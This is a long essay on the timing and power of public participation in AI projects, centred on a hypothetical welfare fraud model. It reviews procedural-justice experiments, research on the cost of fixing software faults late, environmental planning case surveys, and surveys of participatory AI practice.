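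Panels of applicants should be heard even where an elected council already sets the goals. Councils tend to vote on broad aims, such as reducing improper payments, and leave officials to turn them into a search for particular people. Applicants are also a small minority of voters, and some, such as resident foreigners, may have no vote at all. Still, not every panel should have a veto, since defenders of representative government might reasonably object to thirty applicants overruling a council that the whole city elected. Companies, by contrast, set their goals without any election, and Fung and Gray report that most of the contributors to their volume would apply the all-affected principle to companies and other private bodies too.

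The objection is stronger when a legislature has heard from affected people and then required a particular tool. Reopening that decision in a workshop would be unfair to everyone who took part in the earlier debate. In such cases, early public involvement should take place in the legislature, and the agency can consult people on how to use the tool.

Nobody can list in advance everyone an AI system will affect. The people affected by land acquisition are easier to identify. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) cites an Indian law that requires the consent of 80% of affected families before the state acquires land for private companies for public purposes, and a map shows roughly who most of those families are. There is no similar way to identify who will apply for welfare in three years' time. People not yet born pose the same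 problem in an extreme form. Goodin thinks guardians could speak tolerably well for those in the near future. Lagerspetz replies that this would not be participation, because the unborn cannot authorise anyone to represent them.

Even with an incomplete list of the people affected, a project can still consult some of them. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, recommends beginning with those most likely to be harmed, without claiming that they represent everyone. Young warns that a random sample of the public, though it may look fairer, can dilute their concerns with the opinions of people who have little at stake. The welfare office could begin with applicants it wrongly investigated in earlier years, whose names are in its files, and with advice charities that meet families who never apply. Later stages will reveal other affected people, which is a reason to consult again.

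The last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that involving people can make a bad project look legitimate. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. In international development, agencies saw participation as a way to overcome local resistance to their schemes. Where cities require workshops before they grant planning permits, experts may hold the workshops and ignore what people tell them. Participation can make a project look legitimate to the participants too, because people often find a process fairer when they have had a chance to speak, even if it changed nothing. Park (2025), in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for ‘More Inclusive’ AI*, adds that engagement cannot fix inherently harmful systems, such as AI for warfare.

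Early participation offers some protection, because the organisation can still drop the project. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) summarises how Sloane and colleagues distinguish short-term consultation from "participation as justice", a lasting partnership in which communities help decide whether to build a model as well as how. Young observes that methods aimed at improving an existing product give people few chances to question its premise. One can therefore ask whether a goal-setting exercise could have ended with no system. Organisers who cannot describe a result that would have stopped them are collecting comments on a decision they have already made.

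An early meeting can still be a sham. Sloane and colleagues doubt that partnerships can be just when products are built under commercial pressure. People who expect a sham may do better by staying away and organising against the project, as the Brooklyn tenants did with their landlord's facial recognition. Some projects would be wrong even if every participant approved, because they harm people who did not take part or violate rights that a panel cannot waive on others' behalf.

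### Recording who set the goal

If organisations must justify their goals to the people at risk, those people have to be able to find out what the justification was. By the third year of the welfare model, the director may have left, and the remaining staff may think of the search for overpayments as simply what the software does. The argument therefore implies a duty to keep a record, whether or not the law demands one. It should state:

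- who set the goal, and when
- which alternatives they considered, including not using AI
- who they expected to bear the risks, and which of those people they heard before deciding
- each objection, the reply, and any change that resulted
- what evidence would lead them to reopen the decision

Suppose applicants object that the files count honest mistakes as overpayments. The director might reply that staff will separate the two before anyone trains a model, or that the office cannot afford to. If the director promises to separate them, a forum can later check whether staff did. The second reply shows that the office knew of the flaw and went ahead.

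Sloane and colleagues recommend documenting participation, and propose a searchable database of cases in which it failed, so that organisers in different fields can learn from them. Park wants the public to be able to hold decision-makers to their commitments. Both aims require a record that outsiders can read. Officials will be tempted to understate objections, so the people who raised them should be able to correct the entry. The record should name the officials, but it should name residents only if they wish. Otherwise, the director could use the record to blame residents for a goal that officials are responsible for.

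## Experiments on being heard before and after a decision

Researchers can test part of the case for early participation in a laboratory by randomly assigning who speaks, when, and whether speaking changes anything. *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review by MacCoun (2005), traces this research to Thibaut and Walker's work in the 1970s and describes how much citizens care about the process behind a decision. Many of the studies measure procedural fairness, which is how fair people judge a process to be, whatever they think of its result.

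### Speaking before or after the goal is set

The experiment most relevant to the question of timing did not involve AI. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, asked 179 students to produce schedules, with a goal for how many to finish. One group gave its views before the experimenter set the goal, another gave them afterwards, and a third had no chance to give them. The experimenter lowered the goal from 12 schedules to 10 for the students who spoke beforehand, but told those who spoke afterwards that it would not change.

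| When students gave their views | What happened to the goal | Procedural fairness (out of 5) | Perceived control (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the goal was set | It fell from 12 schedules to 10 | 3.70 | 3.26 |
| After the goal was set | It did not move | 3.15 | 2.52 |
| Never | No discussion took place | 2.43 | 1.68 |

The students who spoke before the decision rated the process 0.55 points fairer than those who spoke afterwards. Those who spoke afterwards, to no effect, rated it 0.72 points fairer than those who said nothing, which is a larger gap. Speaking afterwards even raised the students' sense of control, although they had none. Lind, Kanfer and Earley warn that organisations could abuse this.

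The evidence that people benefit from speaking even when they have no influence is firmer than the evidence that speaking before a decision helps more than speaking after it. Neither the silent students nor those who spoke afterwards changed anything, so the chance to speak is the likely reason for the gap between them. The students who spoke beforehand also had some influence and saw its effect. The experiment had no group that spoke early without changing the decision, like the residents whose meeting the welfare director ignored, and no group that spoke late and changed it, like the panel that suspended the model, so we can't tell how much of the 0.55 points is due to timing. The same is true of the results for goal acceptance and performance, since people who have just won a reduction in their goal have an extra reason to accept it and work towards it.

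A favourable result can change how people see the process. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) studied 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They told the workers that an algorithm would decide who earned a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Each worker read a short account of who had built the algorithm, how it worked, whether the company published details about it, and whether staff reviewed its decisions. The workers also saw its error rates, which were either similar or very unequal across sexes, ages and races. Then they submitted their worker ID and learned whether they had passed. There was no algorithm, and the researchers had assigned passes and fails at random.

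Workers who failed rated the process about one point less fair, on a seven-point scale, than workers who passed. Unequal error rates lowered the rating by only 0.4 points. The accounts of how the algorithm was developed had no significant overall effect and together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, but they did affect how much unequal error rates lowered the rating. The drop was about a point larger when an outside company had built the algorithm than when the organisation's computer scientists and other staff had built it together. It was also larger when details were published.

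Wang and colleagues concede that their descriptions may have been too weak. Workers may not have believed a sentence about who built an algorithm, or known what difference it made. No version involved consulting workers, so the experiment doesn't test participation. Still, a random pass affected people's judgement of the process more than evidence of serious bias did. The lower goal could therefore plausibly account for much of the advantage of speaking early in the 1990 experiment.

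### When being heard backfires

The psychologist Robert Folger described a "frustration effect", in which people who speak without result are more dissatisfied than people who never had the chance to speak. One likely reason is that speaking raises hopes. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, found that having a voice in a process makes people think they will get what they want. This danger may be greater in early participation, because every option is still open at the goal-setting stage and residents have more to hope for than at a meeting about the wording of a notice.

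*If you have no intention of considering employee suggestions then don't ask* reports a similar result from a survey of 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare institution. Those who thought their manager was only pretending to be interested in their views spoke up less, and speaking up less was associated with more conflict in their teams. Because this was a survey, the conflict could also be the cause, since people in quarrelsome teams may be quicker to suspect their manager.

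In the 1990 experiment, speaking after the goal was set helped students even though they could not change it. This may be because the experimenter had told them that the goal would not change. Frustration may depend on a broken promise, stated or implied. If so, a city that can change only the appeal route should say so at the start of the meeting.

Psychologists also disagree about why people value a chance to speak. Some think people value it mainly as a way to get results, in which case they should resent it when it fails. Others think people value it for its own sake, as a sign that somebody takes them seriously, so it can satisfy them even when they lose. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment* supports the first explanation. In a survey of 157 production workers about budgeting, voice was linked to fairness through a sense of control, and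 the study did not confirm a separate benefit from self-expression. *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) found some support for the second. In two studies, people assessed their own written assignment after researchers had randomly promised them one of three levels of influence over its evaluation. Those who appreciated the chance to contribute tended to see the process as more just. Probably both motives matter, and the balance between them depends on what is at stake. For example, an applicant who could lose her rent money has more reason to care whether speaking works than a student working on schedules.

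In an experiment reported in *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied what political scientists call losers' consent, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. To remove the effect of winning, they simulated the decisions and told every participant that each had gone against them.

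About half the participants had already spent some 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work. Separately, about half used an interactive chart of other participants before they saw each decision. The chart showed how support for the proposal was distributed and played recordings of people with different views describing their own experiences. This made four groups: interview and chart, interview only, chart only, and neither.

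The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied), but it did not clearly increase their trust in the decision. The chart raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not had an interview, but the estimates imply a gain of only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed participants may have felt more invested in the process and reacted more negatively when the decision went against them, which would be a mild form of the frustration effect.

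These results are only suggestive, because the experiment had four groups of fewer than fifty people. The participants without an interview were also new recruits, while the others had come back for a second session, so the groups may have differed from the start. The experiment was about employment policies rather than an AI project, and it did not vary when people spoke. But it separates feeling heard from trusting the result, which the 1990 experiment could not do. It also suggests that a city should put some effort into explaining its decision. One participant responded "That's not a reason" after learning that a proposal had passed because most people supported it.

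### Trading involvement for performance

People in these experiments judged a process they had been through themselves, but most residents will only read about a city's algorithm, if they hear of it at all. In *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), only 8% of residents of the Pennsylvania county had heard of an algorithm their local governments used. When asked, however, 65% said they were concerned about a lack of public involvement and 73% about transparency.

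Direct questions like these let people ask for everything at once, while a choice experiment makes them give something up. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022) reports two such experiments with more than 3,000 people in Germany. The first was about software that predicts where burglaries will happen, and the second was about both burglary prediction and software that predicts skin cancer.

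The researchers began by describing each algorithm with four features, and gave each feature three levels. In the first experiment they were:

- Stakeholder involvement: none, asking stakeholders for their opinion, or asking for their consent to the algorithm's use.
- Transparency: only the software company understands the algorithm, the police understand its general logic, or independent experts test it.
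- Effectiveness: the algorithm correctly predicts 5, 10 or 15 of every 100 burglaries.
- Running costs: 6, 12 or 18 euros per household per year.

Each respondent then saw ten pairs of algorithms with different mixtures of these features, and each time chose one of the pair or no algorithm at all. Nobody had to say how much they valued involvement. A statistical model worked that out from the choices, by finding the weight for each level that best explained what people picked. The sum of an algorithm's weights is its utility, U, and the model estimates the chance that a respondent picks algorithm A over algorithm B or no algorithm as

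P(A) = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B) + e^U(none)).

In the first experiment, each additional burglary an algorithm predicted per 100 raised its utility by about 0.15. Letting the police understand its general logic raised its utility by about 0.68, as much as predicting about 4.5 more burglaries per 100. If two algorithms differed only in whether the police understood them, about 66% of the people who chose one of them would choose the one the police understood, since the odds would be e^0.68, or about two to one. If the other algorithm predicted five more burglaries per 100, slightly more people would choose that one.

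Involvement also made people more likely to choose an algorithm, but it mattered less than transparency, and respondents would give it up for a gain of a few percentage points. Whether stakeholders gave an opinion or had to consent made no clear difference, although the two are far apart on Arnstein's ladder because people whose consent is required can stop the project. Respondents seem to have cared much more that stakeholders were asked than whether their answer was binding. Even with no involvement and no transparency, respondents preferred the cheapest algorithm to none once it predicted 10 burglaries in 100.

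König and colleagues conclude that citizens are unlikely to put much pressure on governments that care mainly about performance, and that firm accountability rules are therefore more necessary. The results suggest that a city could neglect participation without losing much general support, but they are weaker evidence about how much involvement is worth, for three reasons.

Respondents did not seem to have a fixed idea of what counts as effective. In the second experiment, some saw algorithms that found 5 to 15% of cases and others saw algorithms that found 85 to 95%, yet the first group was no more likely to reject the algorithms than the second. People may have compared the options they were shown rather than judging each rate on its own. If effectiveness had ranged only from 5 to 7%, each point might have seemed more valuable, and respondents might have given up fewer points in exchange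 for involvement. This makes it hard to apply the estimate of "a few percentage points" to another system.

The experiments also defined effectiveness as the share of real cases that an algorithm finds. König and colleagues left out false alarms to keep the task simple, but these may be the main issue for the people affected. If the welfare office lowered its cut-off score, respondents in a choice experiment of this design would see the extra overpayments caught but not the extra needless investigations.

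Finally, the sample represented the German public, most of whom had little personal reason to fear a burglary forecast. König and colleagues found no consistent differences by age, gender or attitude to technology. They accept that people harmed by an algorithm might answer differently, but they did not test this. In Allegheny County, traditionally marginalised groups expressed stronger concern about public algorithms than other residents did.

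### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary the stage at which people take part in an AI project. The 1990 study varied when people were heard but did not involve an AI project, and the German experiments varied how much say stakeholders had but did not specify when they had it. Other research on public attitudes to AI has focused on different questions. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, for instance, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues asked 4,200 American adults about AI in policing. They varied whether a local sheriff or the FBI would use it, whether it would monitor the public or the police, and whether the agency had the resources and expertise to use it well.

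Respondents preferred the local sheriff, but it made no difference to them whether the agency could run the system competently. Competence surely affects how well a system works, so public support is a poor guide to quality. The experiments described here all measured fairness ratings, trust or preferences, and none tested whether participation led to a better system. For example, students' views lowered a goal from 12 schedules to 10, but ratings of the process don't show whether 10 was the better goal.

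The German experiment could not show whether involving stakeholders improves an algorithm, because the researchers varied involvement and effectiveness independently. Involvement can improve performance, for example if welfare applicants point out a flaw in the files and the team repairs it. König and colleagues acknowledge that people may not face the experiment's trade-offs in real life.

An inexpensive experiment could at least separate the effect of timing from the effect of having power over the decision. Researchers could give respondents the same account of a welfare project, varying only when the city consulted applicants (at goal-setting or after deployment) and whether it followed their advice. The four resulting versions would include the two groups that the 1990 experiment lacked. The results would still show only how onlookers judge the process.

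To learn how the timing of consultation affects the quality of a system, researchers would have to let people build one. They might recruit forty small teams and give each the same files and the same complaint from an auditor. Twenty teams would meet applicants before choosing a goal, and twenty only after their model was running on test cases. Within each set, half the teams would have to follow the applicants' advice and half could ignore it. Independent reviewers would run every finished system on the same new applications and count the fraud it found, the honest people it flagged and the unpaid entitlements it missed. They would need all three counts for every team, including any that decided not to build a model, because counting only fraud would give no credit to a team that followed an applicant's advice to look for something else.

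## Evidence from software development and environmental planning

Until someone runs such an experiment, the closest evidence on whether early participation improves results comes from older fields. Software engineers and environmental planners have involved outsiders for decades, and planners do so partly because laws and treaties such as the Aarhus Convention require it. Researchers have compared hundreds of finished projects in these fields but have barely begun to do the same for AI.

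### The cost of a late fix

Software engineers have long believed that faults found late cost far more to fix than faults found early. Barry Boehm reported the pattern in 1976 and made it famous in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. His chart combined data on large systems from IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. In large projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before the software was delivered, while in small projects the curve was flatter. The usual explanation is that by the time somebody notices a wrong sentence in a specification, hundreds of lines of code and dozens of tests may depend on it. If AI projects followed the same curve, that would be a strong practical argument for involving the public early.

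The claim that software faults are harder to fix the later they are found has less evidence behind it than its reputation suggests. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work, and that the original figures were often no longer available. A 2004 report by Stecklein and colleagues listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples. The available results also differed widely. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM said that in large projects a fix after delivery cost more than a hundred times as much as an early one. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

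Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in the records of 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, most of them in the United States and Mexico. Developers had timed their work to the minute and noted the stages at which each fault arose and was removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of faults it revealed, so their figures cover finding and checking as well as repair.

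| Where the fault arose | Median time per fault at the first check | Median time per fault at the last check recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 minutes (design inspection) | 11 minutes (system test) |
| Planning | 8 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (unit test) |
| Requirements | 13 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (system test) |
| Design | 11 minutes (design review) | 14 minutes (acceptance test) |
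| Coding | 10 minutes (code review) | 16 minutes (acceptance test) |

Only planning faults showed a statistically clear increase, which was threefold. The rise was also only threefold for the slowest requirements faults. The slowest tenth took at least 42 minutes at the first review and at least 126 minutes in system testing.

However, these projects were unusually orderly. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method built on careful planning, personal checklists and inspection by colleagues. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it. The teams removed 44% of their faults before coding began. The projects were also small, with medians of six people and about two months. Menzies and colleagues accept that the old rule may still hold for complex systems or badly run projects.

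The records also stop at delivery, so they leave out fixes made after release, which matter most to the case against late participation. Menzies and colleagues reply that earlier studies had reported steep increases well before delivery, so a general effect should have shown up in their data. That is a good argument against treating the hundredfold curve as a law, but it leaves open what a fix costs once a system is in use.

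### Faults and purposes

The 171 teams counted as a defect any change needed to make a finished product "correct", which they could judge only after someone had decided what the product was for. Under the Team Software Process, the team confirms before development starts that management has set clear goals for scope, cost and schedule. A developer who thought the whole system was a mistake would have had no way to record that. The data do include faults that arose before development, but a fault that a developer can fix in ten minutes is unlikely to be a mistake about the product's purpose.

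If the welfare model reads applicants' monthly earnings as weekly, an engineer might correct the fault in an afternoon, whether in the first year or the third. If residents object that the model should look for unpaid entitlements, there is no fault to correct, because every part works as specified. Changing the purpose would mean undoing the data agreements, contract and staffing that commit the city to the current one. Menzies and colleagues make a similar distinction in military projects. Early mistakes in the basic design of an aircraft carrier may be too expensive to change, while engineers can keep revising its lift controls and radar displays.

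Advocates of early participation should therefore stop citing the hundredfold figure. If a fault does little harm while it lasts, a well-run organisation can often wait for people to report it. This supports the earlier suggestion that a confusing letter to applicants needs no meeting at the goal-setting stage. The study didn't measure purposes, so it doesn't affect the argument that they become harder to change over time.

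A bad target variable is partly a fault in the system and partly a mistake about its purpose. The hospital algorithm's target, for example, was easier to replace than to recognise as wrong. Menzies and colleagues could count only the faults that the teams' own reviews and tests caught. An error in a trained model may come from thousands of past decisions by investigators, with no wrong line of code to find. The study's result therefore probably applies well to the ordinary software around a model, such as its forms and notices, but less well to the model itself.

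### Involving the users of software

Researchers have also studied whether software projects do better when they involve users. *User involvement in software development and system success*, by Muneera Bano and Didar Zowghi, reviews 87 empirical studies from 1980 to 2012. User involvement contributed to success in 59 of them, seemed to do harm in 7, and had uncertain results in 21. *A New Look at the Relationship between User Involvement in Systems Development*, a review of 28 studies, also concludes that involvement matters, although earlier attempts to link it to success had produced mixed results.

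Counting favourable studies does not show how large the benefit is, and it gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. Some of the association may also arise because staff have more reason to give their time to a project that is already going well. Bano and Zowghi themselves describe the relationship as neither direct nor simple.

The reviews are least helpful on timing, the basic question of this debate. Requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system should do, is the part of software development closest to goal-setting and problem formulation. Researchers had studied users' involvement for three decades, but Bano and Zowghi observed in *Users' involvement in requirements engineering and system success* that they had paid little attention to which phases of development benefit most from it.

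Users are also different from affected people. In the welfare office, the users are the caseworkers and investigators. They could help design a system that suits them well but still sends investigators to the wrong homes. The software reviews give the city a good reason to involve its staff, but only indirect evidence for involving applicants.

### What environmental planners found

Environmental planning is closer to AI in this respect, since many participants must live with a dam or waste site they will never operate. Much of the evidence comes from case surveys, in which researchers score published accounts of individual projects so that they can compare them.

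Beierle and Cayford used this method on 239 published cases of public involvement in American environmental decisions. Researchers coded more than 100 attributes of each case, according to Beierle's *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*. Success meant doing well on five social goals: bringing public values into decisions, improving their substance, resolving conflict, building trust in institutions, and educating the public.

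According to the National Academies review, fewer than a quarter of the processes built on public meetings and hearings were highly successful, compared with more than 90% of negotiations and mediations. But this comparison ranks processes by intensity, and a negotiation can start early or late, so it doesn't show when to involve the public. Beierle and Cayford also warned that intensive processes sometimes reached agreement by leaving people out or avoiding difficult issues, so they could look better to participants than to everyone else. A city that negotiated its welfare model with two friendly charities might score well for the same reason.

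The National Academies chapter is part of the National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008). Three federal agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency, had asked for a panel to assess whether participation achieves what people hope for. The panel reviewed experiments, comparisons of many cases and practitioners' handbooks, but did not draw its own sample. It judged success by the quality of decisions, their legitimacy to the people concerned, and the capacity of everyone involved to handle the next decision. It concluded that participation improves results on average, but that a badly run process can produce worse results than less participation would have. It gave no overall figure for the size of the benefit.

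One comparison shows how much the results depend on the measure of success. Langbein compared eight EPA rules that the agency had negotiated with interested parties and six that it had made conventionally. The 152 participants rated the negotiated rules better on 13 of 15 criteria, including the quality of the scientific analysis, but the negotiated rules were challenged in court just as often.

Few of the studies the panel reviewed isolated timing from other features of participation, so the clearest support for starting early comes from practitioners. Handbooks on resolving disputes advise agencies to include the public early, and a 1996 National Research Council report on risk urged broad participation, especially while the problem was still being formulated. This experience deserves some weight, because practitioners follow a process from beginning to end and many have seen dozens. But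 they never see how the same project would have gone with a later start. The panel also considered the "power to define the questions to be addressed" critical, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2008).

### Agencies that would have done well anyway

Most of these comparisons suffer from selection bias. Organisations decide for themselves whether and when to consult, and the ones that consult early may be better run in other ways.

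An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 careful agencies and 100 careless ones each run a project, and the timing of consultation has no effect on success. Careful agencies succeed 70% of the time and careless ones 30%. Eighty of the careful agencies consult early, but only twenty of the careless ones do. The 100 early projects produce 56 + 6 = 62 successes, and the 100 late projects produce 14 + 24 = 38. A researcher who compared the two groups would attribute a gain of 24 percentage points to early consultation, when all of it came from the agencies' carefulness. The gain would disappear if the researcher compared careful agencies only with one another, but that would require knowing which agencies were careful.

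Jens Newig, Nicolas Jager and colleagues tried to deal with this problem in the most thorough case survey so far, described in *Learning in participatory environmental governance* (2019). They searched for studies in four languages and found more than 2,000 cases in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 639 had enough detail to code, and the team drew 307 at random, later reduced to 305. Three trained readers scored every case separately, mostly on scales from 0 to 4, and the team averaged their scores.

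The readers rated success by how far the final decision would improve the environment compared with carrying on as before, from −4 for the worst possible decision to 4 for the best. Participants' satisfaction did not count. A plan to take a short stretch of the River Brent in London out of its concrete channel scored 2.6. The score covers only the decision, which an agency might never carry out.

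Jager, Challies and colleagues report in *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?* that the correlations between more participation and better decisions largely disappeared once they controlled for the environmental goals of the authority in charge. Authorities that wanted a strong result also tended to run more intensive processes. Decisions were still better when participants had real influence over them, and also when participants deliberated, exchanging reasons and learning from one another. Citizen representation alone made no significant difference to conservation, although it helped in some kinds of case, such as disputes over where to put an unwanted facility. Welfare applicants are in a similar position to the neighbours of such a facility, since they carry most of the burden of a system meant to benefit everyone.

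*Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?* (Rose, Newig and Jager, 2025) analysed 303 of the cases, again allowing for the agency's motives. A process with one standard deviation more deliberation led to a decision about 0.3 points better on the scale from −4 to 4. The same increase in participants' power added about 0.2, and in the agency's own environmental motives about 0.3. These effects are modest, but the average decision scored less than 1. For problems that would last for decades, the effect of deliberation rose to more than 0.5.

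Allowing for an agency's motives removes only the bias that the readers could see. The readers had to infer those motives from the same case study that described the agency's success, so a flattering account could raise both scores. The National Academies panel acknowledged that researchers who favour participation may also be more likely to study it and to publish favourable results. Selection can also make participation look worse. The panel reviewed a comparison of 20 American estuaries in a participatory federal programme with 10 outside it. People in the programme reported more trust and agreement but cooperated less in practice. One possible reason for the lower cooperation is that the programme had attracted the estuaries with the hardest problems.

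The same database casts some doubt on the idea that participation works by supplying knowledge. Newig and colleagues scored how far each decision drew on local knowledge or new ideas from the process, and the average was only 1.09 out of 4. Scores were higher where participants had more power. But once the researchers accounted for how the process was run, decisions that drew on more knowledge were not significantly better for the environment. A city that hopes to learn from its applicants may therefore not get better results by doing so.

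### Early and late in the environmental cases

None of these statistical models included the stage at which people joined. Newig and colleagues measured how long a process lasted, but even a two-year process can begin after the main choice has been made. Each case also ended with a decision, such as a plan or a permit, so the comparison would exclude participation that began only when a dam was already running. The database can show that some ways of involving people before a decision work better than others, but it cannot be used to compare participation at goal-setting with participation after deployment.

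Rose and colleagues found that decisions scored at least 0.6 points higher when they dealt with an existing environmental problem than when they dealt with one that a proposed project might create. They suggest this is because many of the cases about proposed projects were requests for permits, and granting a permit for a harmful project is bad for the environment whoever took part. These cases also differ in timing, since a developer has often chosen the goal already and the public can only comment on an application to build. The result therefore does not establish that people achieve less once somebody else has set the goal.

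For AI, the environmental research is more useful for deciding how much power to give the public than for deciding when to involve it. An agency that wants to protect a river and a welfare office that wants to treat applicants fairly are both tempted to hold a public meeting and then carry on as planned, and there is no obvious reason why public influence and serious discussion should matter less in the welfare office. The sizes of the effects are unlikely to transfer. Environmental planners usually decide about a particular place, whose residents they can find, and they can judge a plan against decades of ecological research. The welfare office would have to find people who have not yet applied, and decide how many needless investigations are acceptable for each extra overpayment recovered.

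## When AI projects involve the public in practice

Researchers have scored hundreds of environmental decisions for how much the public took part. Researchers studying public involvement in AI have mostly recorded who takes part, at what stage and in which choices, without measuring whether the systems turn out better. Their evidence is patchy, but most of it describes people who join after someone else has set the goal.

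### Eighty published projects

A 2023 review of 80 research papers by Delgado and colleagues provides a baseline. The team searched a large library of computing research and the main AI conferences for papers whose authors had used participatory methods to design an AI system. Two of the researchers coded every paper on four questions, placed each answer on the scale from consulting to owning, and settled disagreements by discussion.

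| Question | What the 80 projects did |
|---|---|
| Why involve people? | All aimed to improve the user experience, 52 to match the system to people's preferences and values, and 8 to let people shape its scope and purpose |
| What could people influence? | The user interface in all 80; the type of model, its inputs, its objective or its cut-off in 8; whether to use AI at all in none |
| Who took part? | Project leaders chose the participants in 74; 6 worked through established relationships with a community; 3 involved the community throughout |
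| What form did it take? | 68 asked people for their preferences or values, through surveys, interviews, role-play and similar methods, and 57 of those did so only once |

If the welfare office followed the usual pattern, applicants could improve the screen where a caseworker reads the score, but would have no say in what the score measured.

The finding that no project let participants rule out AI is partly a result of how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. They looked for descriptions of AI systems, and a team whose participants had talked it out of building one would have had no system to describe. Such cases may exist outside the sample. The low number of projects that let people shape the purpose is harder to attribute to the search, which did not exclude such projects.

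Delgado and colleagues also invited 23 of the papers' authors to an interview, and 12 agreed. They came from universities, companies, a non-profit and the public sector, and many had wanted to involve people more than they did. Those in companies had to fit participation around performance targets set at the top of the organisation. One felt the need to "fight more with management" on behalf of the people the system would affect. Academics had to publish quickly, and their projects often had to fit into a single semester. One had planned several years of work in the hope that outside funding would arrive later. In all sectors, participants in the projects could often discuss how the organisation would use AI but not whether it should.

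One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree because a token exercise can take the place of a more serious one.

Teams short of time often used substitutes for the people affected, such as teachers in place of children, or employees in place of customers from a similar background. Other teams trained a model on people's stated preferences and let it vote for them. In one such project, about how to allocate a resource, participants at first favoured whatever was close to home. After comparing many pairs of options, they started to give weight to poverty and other people's needs. A team that asks people once, at any stage, may record only their initial opinions.

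### Guidance and practice

Most of those projects were academic. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) studied commercial practice by comparing 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten of them. The documents came from 29 organisations outside the private sector, such as the OECD and Amnesty International, and 26 of these organisations recommended involving stakeholders to shift some power over decisions to the people affected.

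When asked why they involved people in a particular system, 58% of practitioners chose understanding stakeholders' needs and 48% chose making the system easier to use. Only 11% chose giving some control to the people it affected.

Of the practitioners surveyed, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. While 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, 11% had involved them. Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it. Only about five respondents had involved the public, so the test could have missed a modest difference, but the survey provides no evidence that companies look for the people most at risk.

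Practitioners most often involved outsiders by having them try out prototypes or by testing usability, and about four in ten reported each. Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement came once the team had something to show, which usually means during testing, after the goal is chosen but before deployment. None of the ten had worked out a system's objective together with its users or other affected people. Almost all described an objective that their management or a client had imposed. But three used outside feedback to check whether that objective was worth pursuing, which leaves open the possibility of dropping it.

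Deadlines and budgets are only part of the explanation. Eight interviewees said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. "People are managing egos and careers," one said. Another had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about bad press. A manager with a favourite project has more to fear from a meeting about its goal, which could end the project, than from a usability test, which might move a button.

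The practitioners were mostly men in the UK. The recruitment notices mentioned stakeholder involvement, so those who responded were probably keener on it than their colleagues. If so, ordinary projects involve the public even less than theirs. The survey also provides little evidence about the few companies that build general-purpose models, some of which have run their own public involvement exercises.

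Even governments, which answer to the public, may involve citizens little in AI projects. For *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024), Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had worked on algorithms for Dutch public bodies, nearly all in social security. The interviewees mentioned developers 189 times and the people the data described 22 times. Counting mentions is a crude measure, especially as the researchers set out to study communication inside projects and interviewed no citizens. But the interviewees also said that citizens were largely absent and should have a bigger part.

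One of them recalled that citizens had once rejected a municipality's model and attributed this to misunderstanding, saying "It was more of a general no to technology". The citizens may have misunderstood the proposal, but a general no is a legitimate answer to the question of whether to build something.

Speakers at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) described the same habit in the United States. Gloria Washington of Howard University said that communities often join the conversation only after something has harmed them, and that this takes their time and money. Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan had stopped asking for comments after the main decisions and started sharing those decisions from the outset. In her experience, this makes a team much more likely to anticipate harm. Like the advice in the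 planners' handbooks, this is a practitioner's judgement rather than a comparison of projects.

### Buying a system that somebody else designed

A city that buys its AI may not go through most of the stages of building it. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities could not develop their own AI. When such a city looks for a welfare model, the vendor may already have chosen the target variable and the training data, so residents who want to influence either will have to speak before the city picks a product.

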